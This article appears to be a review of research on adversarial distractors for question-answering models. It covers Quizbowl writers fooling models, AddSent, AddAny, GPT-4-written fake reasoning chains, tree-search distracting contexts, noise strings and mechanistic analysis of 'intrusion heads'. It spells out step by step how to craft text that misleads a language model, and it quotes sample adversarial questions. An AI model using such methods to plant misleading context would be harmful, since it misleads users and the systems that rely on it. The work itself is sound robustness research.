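1. Choose a passage with at least two possible answers of the same type. The passage names two cities, Bergen and Oslo.
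2. List those candidates and note how prominent each one is. Bergen is in the first sentence and Oslo is at the very end.
3. Make a less prominent candidate the correct answer. Here that is Oslo, where Lindqvist spent eleven years on the stage.
4. Borrow wording from near another candidate, and paraphrase the wording near the correct answer. The sentence about Bergen also mentions that she "joined a touring theatre company at nineteen", and "eleven years" can become "over a decade".
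5. Check that people can still find the answer and that no other answer is defensible.

The resulting question is "In which city did Lindqvist, who joined a touring theatre company at nineteen, perform for over a decade?" The plain version for comparison is "In which city did Lindqvist perform for over a decade?" Both use the same paraphrase, so any difference between the model's answers comes from the borrowed clause.

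Much of a question's difficulty probably comes from the fourth step. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that the contest's model often named the right person even when the passage contained several other names. Adding other candidates is therefore often not enough to mislead a model, and the question also needs a clue that favors one of them.

Kovatchev and colleagues did not publish a separate error rate for each strategy, so how much each one contributes is unknown. Their 62% error rate covers questions with meaningful distractors and questions that were hard for other reasons, such as a confusing sentence structure. It can't show whether distractors caused more errors than noise. A single question can also combine strategies. The Opry question, for example, pairs a misleading date with reasoning about time. Sorting the questions by strategy would therefore not fully separate the effects,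 and the writers would also have needed a plain version of each question for comparison.

### Writing with the model's guesses in view

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) showed writers the model's guesses while they were still writing a question, whereas contest teams had to finish a question before they learned how the model would answer it. The writers came from Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get easier, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The model has no passage to search, so it has to link the clues to one of the thousands of people, places and works it saw as answers in training.

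The writers attacked two models. One was a search system that matched words in the clues against existing text, and the other was a recurrent neural network trained on past Quizbowl questions. As a writer typed, the interface showed the model's top five guesses, the point at which it first got the answer right, and the words that had most influenced it. For the neural network, the interface estimated the importance of each word as

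$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i} \cdot v_i$$

where $f$ is the model's score for its prediction and $v_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$. This approximates how much the score would drop if the word were missing, and it's much faster than deleting each word in turn.

In one example from the study, a writer used this feedback to revise a question whose answer was Johannes Brahms. The first draft began with Karl Ferdinand Pohl showing the composer some pieces, and the system got the answer almost at once. The writer noticed that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaced it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The writer also added that Ignaz Pleyel might have written the theme in question, and the system guessed Chopin. When the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" gave the answer away again, the writer put it in German, and the system failed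 again.

Most of these edits removed helpful wording without pointing to a particular wrong answer, but another writer added a misleading clue. The original question asked for the shapes made by passing a plane through a solid, and the search system correctly answered "conic section". The writer deleted the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" and described the solid with the formula ⅓πr²h. The system then answered "sphere". The feedback showed the writer which helpful words to remove and whether the new clue worked.

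Wallace and colleagues examined the editing history of 100 questions and sorted them by what made them hard, with some questions in more than one category:

| What made the question hard | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased clues | 38% |
| Clues the models had not seen | 26% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 25% |
| Combining familiar clues | 15% |
| Entity-type distractors | 7% |
| Logic or calculation | 5% |

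An entity-type distractor is a clue that suggests the wrong type of answer. One question began with the clue that "he" was edited into the film *Contact*, then asked for the American president who played the saxophone on *The Arsenio Hall Show*. The neural network answered Don Cheadle, an actor, although its training data included the clue about Bill Clinton's saxophone. Cheadle is not a competing candidate, because the question asks for a president. This kind of distractor would probably have worked less well on the contest's model, which was very good at recognising answer types, so the Texas team mostly needed wrong answers of the right type.

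The 7% measures how often writers used such distractors, not how well they worked. Paraphrasing may have been more common because the interface highlighted the words that gave the answer away, so writers could easily see what to replace. The collection also includes some questions that the model answered correctly, because writers were allowed to submit them.

### What the Quizbowl questions did to people and models

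The finished collection has 1,213 questions by 115 writers, with 807 questions aimed at the search system and 406 at the neural network. To check that people could answer them, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of the adversarial questions with 60 from a national high school championship and read them to experienced players. The players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial questions significantly earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, versus 28.3% for the ordinary ones.

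The models did much worse. One neural network that the writers had never seen scored 54.1% on ordinary questions and 32.4% on the first round of adversarial ones, even after reading every clue. Obscure answers can't explain much of this drop, because the answers to the adversarial questions had appeared in training 14.9 times on average, compared with 16.9 for ordinary questions.

Live matches gave a similar result. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions. On 40 questions written against the search system, a human team of comparable strength beat the Quizbowl system by 300 to 30. Those questions were not written against the Quizbowl system either, although it included a search component.

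This is good evidence that people can write questions that are hard for models and no harder for humans. It's weaker evidence about distractors, because few of the questions contained one. People might find those few harder than the rest with little effect on an average over 60 questions.

### Is the belt question fair?

The belt question is open to objection because the passage mentions sharp boundaries only for narrow belts. A reader could infer that wide belts have blurred edges, and then a belt that is far from its star and sharply bounded would fit neither description. The passage describes belts that astronomers have seen, so other possible belts may belong to neither of the two kinds.

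"Wide" is still the better answer because the contest's rules called for an answer from the passage, and only "wide" is consistent with everything in it. A radius of 80 to 90 AU contradicts the description of narrow belts, while nothing in the passage explicitly rules out a wide belt with sharp boundaries.

The wording is also ambiguous. "A radius between 80 and 90 AU" could describe a belt that starts 80 AU from its star and ends at 90. Such a belt would be only 10 AU across, which most people would call narrow, so someone who read the question this way might reasonably give the same answer as the model.

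A small change would make the question fairer: "Some belts have relatively sharp boundaries. How would one classify a belt with a radius of 85 AU?" This version keeps the distracting phrase but no longer applies it to the belt being classified, and it gives the radius as a single number. If the model still answered "narrow belts", the mistake would be much harder to excuse.

### When the accepted answer is doubtful

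Romero's walkway example shows how easily a writer can overlook a second valid answer. In his message, he paraphrased the question as "At what times is the eastern walkway open to pedestrians only?" His team's answer gave the weekend hours, 5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during daylight saving time. But according to the same passage, on weekdays the walkway is open to pedestrians and bicycles until 3:30 pm and to pedestrians only for the rest of the day.

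The full answer therefore includes weekday afternoons as well as weekends, and no single span of the passage states it neatly. The model's answer, 5:00 am to 3:30 pm, was wrong on either reading, because bicycles are allowed at those times. But the question as paraphrased breaks the rule that a question must have exactly one valid answer. A validator who only checked whether the model was wrong would miss the problem. Adding "at weekends" would fix the question.

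The question about conic sections has a different flaw. The writer called one-third pi r squared times height an area, but it is the volume of a cone. A person who knows the formula can still tell that the solid is a cone, so the intended answer is still correct, but the false clue makes the model's mistake less informative. Writers can easily introduce errors like this when they are concentrating on how the model responds, so someone else should check the question without seeing the model's answer.

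### Can unusual questions measure a model?

Even if every question is valid, a collection of them may be a poor test. In his keynote at the same workshop, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* (2022), Sam Bowman objected to using such questions as a fixed test for comparing future models. He argued that writers who hunt for failures produce an unrepresentative mix of questions, and that the resulting test can change the ranking of models arbitrarily, putting those that resemble the attacked model at a disadvantage. Bowman also co-wrote a paper in the workshop's proceedings with Phang, Chen and Huang, titled *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

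The Quizbowl study supports the second objection. Questions written to fool the search system also made the neural networks perform worse, but questions written to fool the neural network had little effect on the search system. A test containing only the second set would have made the search system look too good compared with the neural networks, simply because of which system the writers had targeted.

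The first objection applies to the contest. The Texas team looked for surprising details, skipping passages that seemed unpromising, and Romero Diaz and colleagues acknowledged that some of their own questions were unnatural. A 62% error rate on such questions is not an estimate of how often the model would fail ordinary users. The organisers still planned to use the contest's questions to test models in a second track, where teams competed to supply the best training data.

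Kovatchev and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism by arguing that unusual questions are still legitimate language. This is a good defence of the individual questions, because people do ask who directed a film after reading about its star, and a model that names the star has made a real mistake however rare the question is. But the reply doesn't address the ranking problem or show how often such mistakes would occur in normal use. Bowman himself accepted that adversarial questions are useful for finding the conditions under which models fail, and the Texas team's examples are most convincing as evidence of those conditions.

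## How are distractors generated automatically?

Most programs that generate distractors add misleading material to an existing question with a known answer. Each altered question can then be compared with its original, which wasn't possible with the contest questions. The added material must not change the correct answer, which is hard to ensure when nobody has thought about the particular question.

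### AddSent

A program called AddSent produced the sentence about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang explain its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. The program swaps nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "Domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC".
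2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. The program has 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer. It classes the correct answer here only as a proper noun, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. This gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
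4. Have people correct the statement. Five crowdworkers each edit it, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

The program adds each surviving version to the end of the passage, runs the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. If the first step finds nothing to alter, or the crowdworkers reject every version, the passage stays as it was.

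To find a similar name, the program picks the nearest one in an embedding space, where each word is a list of numbers and words with similar uses lie close together. The alterations keep the original answer correct, because a fact about NBC's foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution. The new sentence still shares many words with the question, including "division", "handles" and "television distribution". The fake answer, Central Park, is much cruder. It isn't a division of anything, so a reader who thought about the sentence for a moment would find it absurd.

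Jia and Liang tested AddSent on 1,000 SQuAD questions and sixteen published reading models, twelve of which they had not used while developing it. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the best model reached only 46.6.

A simpler variant, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model. The sixteen models average about 47 on it, so roughly three quarters of the fall came from the sentences themselves and the rest from choosing the worst one for each model. Choosing the worst result also understates human performance. Crowdworkers scored 79.5 on AddSent, but this figure takes the worst result from up to five versions of each passage, each read by a different group, and at least one group will often make a mistake by chance. Their score of 89.2 on AddOneSent is a fairer measure.

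Sentences chosen to fool one model also fooled others. The reading model Match-LSTM scored 39.0 with random sentences, about 32 with sentences chosen to fool three other models, and 27.3 with sentences chosen to fool Match-LSTM itself. This suggests that the models had largely the same weakness.

The questions that models still got right fit the overlap prior. For one of the strongest models, 41.5% of these questions shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the questions it newly got wrong. The sentence with the correct answer presumably matched the question more closely than the fake one did. Models also failed less often on short questions, since changing one word in a question like "Who directed the film?" may leave AddSent's fake sentence with almost nothing in common with it.

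### Decoys for questions that need two passages

A multi-hop question requires facts from two or more places. HotpotQA, a widely used set of these questions, supplies ten paragraphs with each question, only two of which are needed. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The reader must identify the film as *End of Days* and then look for the year.

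A model may be able to answer correctly without doing the first step. If only one of the ten paragraphs mentions Guns N' Roses and a promo, the year in that paragraph is the answer, and the model doesn't need to know who starred in the film. A decoy removes this shortcut. If another paragraph said that the band performed a promo for a different film in 1992, the model would have to identify the right film to choose between the two years.

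Jiang and Bansal introduced AddDoc, a method for building decoy paragraphs, in 2019. As Bhuiya and colleagues describe it, AddDoc takes the answer and the titles of the paragraphs needed to reach it, and alters words and phrases to produce a fake paragraph. They call it the most successful method for exposing weaknesses in models trained on HotpotQA, but it did not lower the F1 scores of the newer models they tried. On 2,000 questions, Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7 and Llama-2-70B from 53.9 to 54.6, while Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0.

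These models weren't necessarily taking both steps. In a separate test, Bhuiya and colleagues removed one of the two needed paragraphs, and Llama-2-13B still scored 44.2, compared with 68.7 on intact questions. It must have guessed from the remaining text or recalled the answer. They think AddDoc failed because nothing else in the context refers to its fake paragraphs, so a model that looks for connected facts isn't led to them.

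### A complete false chain

One method invents both steps of a false reasoning chain. For example, one question asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The program starts from two simpler questions, one asking for the arena and the other for its capacity. It then finds a detail it can change while the question still makes sense, here replacing "home" with "playoff". GPT-4 invents an answer to the changed question, Maple Leaf Arena, and writes two paragraphs in the style of Wikipedia. One places the team's playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives the arena's capacity as 4,500. These replace two irrelevant paragraphs in the context, so the number of paragraphs stays the same.

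The real arena holds 4,000 people and has 3,677 seats. To avoid answering 4,500, a model has to distinguish home games from playoff games. The difference is small, especially since teams also play playoff games at home.

All the models that Bhuiya and colleagues tested did worse with these chains. The table gives the F1 scores for questions with four fake paragraphs:

| Model | Original paragraphs | With four fake paragraphs |
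|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40.9 | 26.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.7 | 51.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4 (part of a test on 250 questions) | 91.1 | 77.0 |

GPT-3.5 had the largest relative drop in performance. GPT-4 was the most robust, even though it had written the paragraphs. All five models are now several generations old.

Bhuiya and colleagues compared fake paragraphs that formed a chain with fake paragraphs taken from different chains, to see whether the chain itself misleads models or just the presence of more paragraphs that resemble the right ones. The connected paragraphs lowered the three open models' scores more, most clearly for Llama-2-13B, which lost 15.2 points with connected paragraphs and 7.0 with unconnected ones. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with the unconnected paragraphs. The two conditions also used different questions, so I would not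 read much into the smaller gaps. Unconnected paragraphs still lowered every model's score, which AddDoc's paragraphs had not done, so some of the effect must come from how closely GPT-4's paragraphs imitate the real ones.

### Wrong options chosen by a model

In a multiple-choice test, a program can change the wrong options without changing the question. Random options are often easy to dismiss because they are of the wrong type or unrelated to the topic. A program can instead gather many candidates, run a model on them, and keep the ones the model is most likely to choose. QASC, a set of eight-choice school science questions, used models to choose its options.

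This makes the test harder but targets it at the model that chose the distractors, so Bowman's objection to contest questions also applies here.

Another method, which researchers have applied to biomedical questions, replaces an entity in a wrong option with one more closely related to the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is paracetamol and a wrong option is insulin. People write about ibuprofen and paracetamol, both painkillers, in similar ways, so ibuprofen is much closer to paracetamol in an embedding space than insulin is and would make a more tempting wrong option.

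Always choosing the nearest term would sometimes give a question two correct answers. For example, acetaminophen is very close to paracetamol because it is the same drug under its American name. Sampling terms at various distances gives the designer some control over how similar the options are, but someone who knows the subject still has to check them.

### Searching for a distracting context

The programs described so far mostly produce a distractor in one pass. A search instead tests each distractor on the model and builds on the attempts that come closest to working. Jia and Liang had already searched this way with AddAny, which produces ungrammatical strings of words. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a search to write fluent sentences, and reports an average fall in performance of over 45% on four benchmarks. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025)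 introduced the method earlier that year and describes it in detail.

One of their multiple-choice questions asks what is made of minerals. The options are alcohol, electricity, car engines and Stonehenge, and the correct answer is Stonehenge. The search proceeds as follows:

1. For each wrong option, a language model writes one sentence that hints at it without naming it or contradicting the correct answer. The sentence for car engines begins "Many complex machines rely on various minerals for their components".
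2. The program adds each sentence to a separate copy of the question. It discards copies whose meaning a model judges to have changed, and copies more than ten times as long as the original.
3. The target model answers each copy five times. If it is wrong every time, the copy counts as a success.
4. The program picks the most promising of the other copies and repeats the process on it, adding further sentences.

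The final version of the minerals question also included a sentence about fermentation, evidently meant for alcohol. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Stonehenge" to the plain version and "car engines" to this one.

The search decides which copy is most promising by giving each one a value,

$$V = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)\cdot d^{-\gamma}$$

where $r$ is the share of the five answers that were correct and $d$ is the copy's depth in the search tree. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. At depth 1, a copy that the model gets right once in five tries has a value of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while one that it gets right four times has a value of about 12. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 only halves the value. In practice, then, the search nearly always continues from the copy that the model finds hardest.

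This search succeeded on 59% of questions. It succeeded on 57% without the depth term and 53% without the model's success rate. The larger drop is only six points, so most of the success probably comes from making several attempts at each question.

A small model trained on the results of earlier searches raised the rate to 82% by filtering out questions on which a search was unlikely to succeed. It did not improve the distractors themselves. The 59% may also be somewhat too high, because the published algorithm counts a question as a success if the target model always gets it wrong even before a distractor is added.

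In one comparison, seven models averaged 84.3% on the original questions and 32.3% on the output of the search. When a language model wrote distracting material from a single prompt, with no search, the same models averaged 77.4%. The gap between the two methods partly reflects selection, because the search keeps only the copies on which its target model, GPT-4o-mini, fails. A very low score for that model was therefore close to guaranteed, and it scored 18.5%.

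The other models' scores are better evidence, because nobody selected the questions for them. GPT-4o fell from 94.0% to 39.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.9% to 49.5%. As with AddSent, distractors that fool one model tend to fool others. These were strong models in 2024, and we can't infer from these scores how current ones would do.

### Does the correct answer survive?

Huang and colleagues asked five computer science students to compare 800 altered questions with their originals and say whether the answer was still the same. The next table sets the students' verdicts beside the average fall in accuracy across the seven models, calculated from the published scores in a larger run:

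| Question set | Average fall in accuracy | Answer unchanged, according to students |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 58 points | 91.0% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 57 points | 94.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 38 points | 98.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 29 points | 99.0% |

The models' scores fell most on the sets where the students most often thought the answer had changed. Changed answers can explain only a little of that fall, since 9% of the questions can't account for a drop of 58 points. But the students had an easier job than the models, because they saw the original question next to the altered one and only had to say whether the answer was consistent. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers had to find the answer in the altered passage, which is a much better test of whether people can still answer the question.

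Some of the published examples also look doubtful. One question is how drinking coffee affects growth, and the accepted answer is that it doesn't. The search added a statement that, according to some studies, too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and so affect growth, which is evidence against the accepted answer. A model that changes its answer after reading this has been misled only in the sense that it relied on the text it was given, like the models that read false statements in *MisleadQA*. The question about minerals is less doubtful, although on a strict reading one could argue for the engine.

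Bhuiya and colleagues checked their paragraphs more thoroughly. They found no contradictions in a sample of 100 examples in which the program had changed a name. Among 132 in which it had changed some other word, they found 13 and threw them out. Jia and Liang found one bad sentence in their own sample, and it had a similar cause. AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changed the meaning. Swapping one name for another is fairly safe, but a program that replaces an ordinary word can easily pick a near-synonym or a word that doesn't exclude the original.

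They also gave five people 49 questions, along with the relevant lines from the real and fake paragraphs. Participants averaged 70.6% correct, and some said the answer was a bit tricky to find. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the distractors don't trouble humans. I'm less sure, because nobody answered the same questions without the fake lines, and 70.6% is not obviously a good score for people reading only a few sentences.

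### What automation gains and risks

Automatic generation makes it easier to produce distractors in large numbers. The contest teams and the Quizbowl writers had to write every question by hand, while Huang and colleagues' search costs less than one US cent per altered question. AddSent was much less automatic than it looks, because up to eight crowdworkers worked on each sentence. Jia and Liang left out that step when they needed a distractor for every question in the training set.

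Programs also let researchers control what they add. AddSent changes only the passage, and Bhuiya and colleagues could vary whether two fake paragraphs were connected without changing the rest of the method. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate mathematics problems from graphs of the reasoning steps needed to solve them, so they know exactly where each distractor enters.

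The most serious risk arises when a program keeps every distractor that appears to make a model fail. Some distractors accidentally change the correct answer, and the program keeps these too, because a model that gives the new answer is marked wrong. Suppose a program writes 1,000 distractors and 20 of them are faulty in this way. If the model is misled by 10% of the valid ones, the program keeps 98 valid distractors and the 20 faulty ones, so 17% of its output is faulty. If a better model is misled by only 1%, the program keeps about 10 valid distractors and the same 20 faulty ones, so two thirds of its output is faulty.

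These numbers are invented, and the checks above found far fewer faults, but those checks involved models that were easy to fool. As models improve, the same program will produce a worse test unless people check more of what it keeps.

Automatic distractors can also be easy to recognise. AddSent always puts its distractor sentence last and uses the same fake answer for every question of a given type. A model that Jia and Liang retrained on its output seemed to have learned little more than to ignore the last sentence and those fake answers. Distractors written by a language model are more varied but still repeat some patterns. Five of the ten altered questions that Huang and colleagues print in full contain an added sentence that begins with "Many".

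## How do noise and added complexity lead a model into error?

A program can also search for words that don't point to any particular answer. Researchers call the result noise, but they also use the term for wording that makes a question hard to parse and for coherent text about an unrelated subject. Some use it for problems with shuffled sentences or missing information. These kinds of noise cause errors in different ways, so a high error rate from one doesn't reliably predict a high error rate from the others.

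### Strings of words chosen against the model

AddAny, a program from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, adds ten words to the end of a passage and doesn't require them to form a sentence. The search works as follows:

1. Start with ten random words from the 1,000 most common in English.
2. Pick one position in the string and try out other words there, namely 20 random common words and every word in the question.
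3. Keep the word that gives the model the lowest expected score.
4. Do the same for the other nine positions, then go through the whole string again, up to six times in all. Stop as soon as the model's top answer has no words in common with the correct one.

If three rounds fail, the program starts four more random strings and works on them in parallel. For a ten-word question, it tries about 300 versions per string in each round.

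The expected score in the third step is

$$E = \sum_a p(a)\, F_1(a, a^*)$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $a$, and $a^*$ is the correct answer. Suppose the model gives "Tomas Varga" a probability of 0.9 and "Mara Lindqvist" 0.1, so that $E$ is 0.9. A word that lowers Varga's probability to 0.7 doesn't change the model's answer, but it lowers $E$ to 0.7, so the program keeps it and builds on it. This requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas AddSent needs only its answers.

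For "Who directed the film?", AddAny might produce something like "film who early directed the hand who film city directed" (an invented example). Jia and Liang ran the search against single and ensemble versions of two reading models, and the average F1 of the four fell from 75.7 to 6.7. AddSent lowered the same average to 31.3, but it chose from at most five sentences per question, while AddAny could make thousands of attempts.

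Much of the drop in the average came from the question's own words. In a variant called AddCommon, the program could use only common words, and the average still fell to 46.1, a large drop for ten words unrelated to the question.

The strings also worked much better on the model they were written for than on others. When Jia and Liang tried each model's strings on the other three, the scores averaged about 51. Roughly 25 points of the original drop therefore carried over to other models, and the remaining 44 depended on fitting the string to one model. The words are random only at the start of the search, so AddAny's score of 6.7 estimates the effect of the worst string rather than a typical one.

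A string like this counts as noise because it names no candidate answer and a writer couldn't predict which wrong answer it would produce. But it also relies on word overlap, as many meaningful distractors do. Jia and Liang checked 100 failures and found no string that contradicted the correct answer. They didn't test people on the strings, because the search needs too many responses to run on a person. Most readers would presumably notice that the last ten words of the passage were gibberish and ignore them.

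### The drop of up to 93%

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) reported in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* that noise such as random strings lowered accuracy by up to 93%. They chose the words in these strings to minimise the probability of the correct option, using a version of AddAny adapted to multiple-choice tests, so the strings were not actually random.

They tested six models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and MedMCQA, a set of medical ones. This table gives the models' accuracy on questions that each could already answer without a passage:

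| Model | SciQ | SciQ with string | MedMCQA | MedMCQA with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4% | 56.5% | 84.1% | 75.7% |
| BigBird | 99.1% | 36.7% | 83.9% | 65.5% |
| Longformer | 99.5% | 71.4% | 84.9% | 61.7% |
| RoBERTa | 99.5% | 20.0% | 88.3% | 76.6% |
| ALBERT | 99.2% | 55.0% | 76.6% | 41.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.4% | 4.0% | 84.1% | 63.3% |

The 93% comes from DistilBERT's drop on SciQ. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, lost only about 21 points on the medical questions.

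DistilBERT's score of 4.0% is good evidence that the search found strings that steered it away from the correct option. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% of four-choice questions right, so noise that only destroyed DistilBERT's ability to use the passage should have left its score near 25%.

Three other models, T5-small, T5-base and BART, wrote their own answers instead of choosing an option. Their scores on SQuAD fell by only 3 to 10 points, and on one part of another dataset, T5-base's score rose from 27.2% to 37.7% with the string. Shaier and colleagues suggest that these models may be less susceptible to noise, or that the search was weaker in this setting, where it chose words that made the correct answer less predictable to the model. I favour the second explanation because T5-base improved.

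Shaier and colleagues also studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but left them out of the test with strings because they lacked the model access it required. The models they tested with strings were small and are now several generations old. The result is best read as a warning about those models under a targeted attack, and it doesn't measure how often stray text would cause an error in ordinary use.

### Questions that are hard to parse

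A writer can also make the question itself harder to process. One way is a garden-path sentence, which leads the reader to one interpretation and then forces a different one. In the standard example, "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people read "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell".

The Texas team used this method in a question about the singer Buddy Holly whose last word changes the question's meaning. The correct answer was Holly, but the model answered "Dion", another singer.

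The passage about *The Salt Road* allows a similar question: "Who was the man Lindqvist starred opposite directed by?" Until the words "directed by", the question seems to ask for Lindqvist's co-star, Henrik Dahl. It actually asks who directed Dahl, and the answer is Tomas Varga. A model that settles on the first interpretation will answer "Henrik Dahl".

A garden-path question doesn't fit neatly under noise. Its grammar makes it complex, but also points to a particular competing answer that a writer could predict in advance. The question can therefore be both noise and a meaningful distractor.

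Two comparisons would help show why a model got such a question wrong. The first uses a plain version with the same content, such as "Who directed the man Lindqvist starred opposite?" If the model gets that wrong too, the garden path probably wasn't the problem. The second uses the question without its ending. If the model gives the same answer with and without "directed by", it has probably ignored those words. The answer "Dion" alone isn't enough to show this for the Buddy Holly question, since a model might also choose it simply because it's a name and the answer should be a person.

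The team's question about Hogwarts relies on coreference, meaning that different words refer to the same person or thing. It asks whose death the wizards who started the school were worried about, and a reader has to make three connections:

1. "The wizards who started the school" are the founders.
2. What worried the founders was how to select students "after their deaths".
3. "Their" refers back to the founders.

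The answer is therefore the group the question has just described. This is unusual, because questions rarely contain their own answers. A model that has learned to look for somebody new will rule out the founders and look for another candidate. That may also have contributed to its answer, "Godric Gryffindor".

Added complexity was less effective than these two examples suggest. Kovatchev and colleagues report that the model could often handle complex syntax. This may be because it didn't need to parse the question very thoroughly. If a model mostly relies on the answer type and on shared words, rearranging the clauses of a question leaves both cues in place. On this view, complex grammar causes errors mainly when it changes which answer best matches those cues, as "directed by" does.

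Complex wording can also make a question unfair. People misread garden-path sentences too, and recover only if they notice the mistake and reread. In "Who was the man Lindqvist starred opposite directed by?", a hurried person might well answer "Henrik Dahl". Writers need to run the same checks here as they do for distractors, preferably with people who haven't seen the plain version.

### Text about something else

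Coherent text about an unrelated subject is probably the most common kind of noise in practice, because a model's prompt often includes search results and earlier conversation that have nothing to do with the question. Kukreja and colleagues compared it with other kinds of text in front of the prompt "The capital of Germany is", with these changes in the raw score for "Berlin":

| Text before the prompt | Kind of text | Change in score |
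|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Correct answer | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Related fact | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | Random word | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | Irrelevant sentence | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Longer irrelevant sentence | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | False answer | −2.6 |

If the score for "Berlin" falls by 1.1 and every other score stays the same, "Berlin" becomes about three times less likely relative to any other word. A fall of 2.3 makes it about ten times less likely.

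The longer sentence about computers lowered the score for "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did. The false statement could still be more harmful than this small difference suggests, because it also gives the model a specific wrong city to name, and the table includes only the scores for "Berlin".

The sentence about France, by contrast, contains a competing candidate, Paris, but raises the score for "Berlin", presumably because it indicates that a country's capital should come next. A wrong answer of the right type can therefore help if the surrounding text makes clear which question it answers.

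The table covers a single prompt. For a broader test, Kukreja and colleagues used many short factual prompts and five open models. They measured the score of the correct answer and also its lead over the strongest wrong answer:

| Model | Unrelated fact: score | Unrelated fact: lead | Unrelated paragraph: score | Unrelated paragraph: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
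| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

The correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer matters more than its score, because a model that always gives its top-scoring answer makes a mistake only when a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one. In Llama, an unrelated fact lowered the correct answer's score by 1.45 but its lead by only 0.28, so the strongest wrong answer's score must have fallen by most of that amount too. In Qwen, the unrelated fact helped. The 100-token paragraphs (approximate length) reduced the lead in all five models, by 0.73 to 1.26 on average. This is enough to cause an error when the model is already close to choosing another answer, but a model that strongly favours the correct answer would usually still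 give it.

The correct answer's score fell as the irrelevant text got longer, but the fall levelled off at about 50 tokens, so a writer gains little by padding a question beyond the first few sentences. Moving the irrelevant text to the middle or end of the prompt made little difference. The score also fell when the text concerned the same country as the prompt but a different fact about it. Such text resembles the sentence about the cinema with 240 seats, which is about the right film but has nothing to do with its director.

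### What happens inside the model

A sentence naming Munich would understandably hurt "Berlin" because it introduces another possible capital, but a sentence about computers mentions no alternative. Kukreja and colleagues followed the computation through the model to find out where the support for "Berlin" goes.

Besides attention heads, a language model of this kind has layers called MLPs, which process each position in the text separately. At the word "Germany", the MLPs add information associated with the country. Kukreja and colleagues found that the irrelevant text left the strength of this contribution effectively unchanged. The model evidently keeps its other associations with Germany, but the measurement excluded the correct answer, "Berlin", so it doesn't show whether that association survived.

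The MLPs treat "Computers" similarly, adding words associated with computers. Some attention heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. To confirm that the heads were copying, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the information at one word's position with another word's, while keeping the heads' attention fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the replacement.

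Other heads, in the middle layers, are more selective and attend strongly to the answer when the text contains it. They gave 19 to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in a relevant sentence and only about 1% to unrelated filler. But they also attended strongly to a wrong answer of the expected type, even in an irrelevant sentence. For example, they could attend to a city like Madrid in a sentence that had nothing to do with capitals.

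This resembles the answer-type prior in older reading models. It also helps explain why a meaningful distractor has an advantage over a sentence about computers. Attention alone doesn't cause an error, though, as the sentence about Paris showed.

If these selective heads mostly pass over the irrelevant sentence, something else must weaken the correct answer. Kukreja and colleagues looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and also supported the correct answer less when it was there. They gave each head $h$ a score,

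$$s(h) = \text{average of } a_h \cdot \max\left(0,\; D_h^{\text{alone}} - D_h^{\text{irrelevant}}\right)$$

where $a_h$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text from the last position, and $D_h$ is how much the head directly adds to the correct answer's score, with the prompt alone or with irrelevant text before it. They called the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads.

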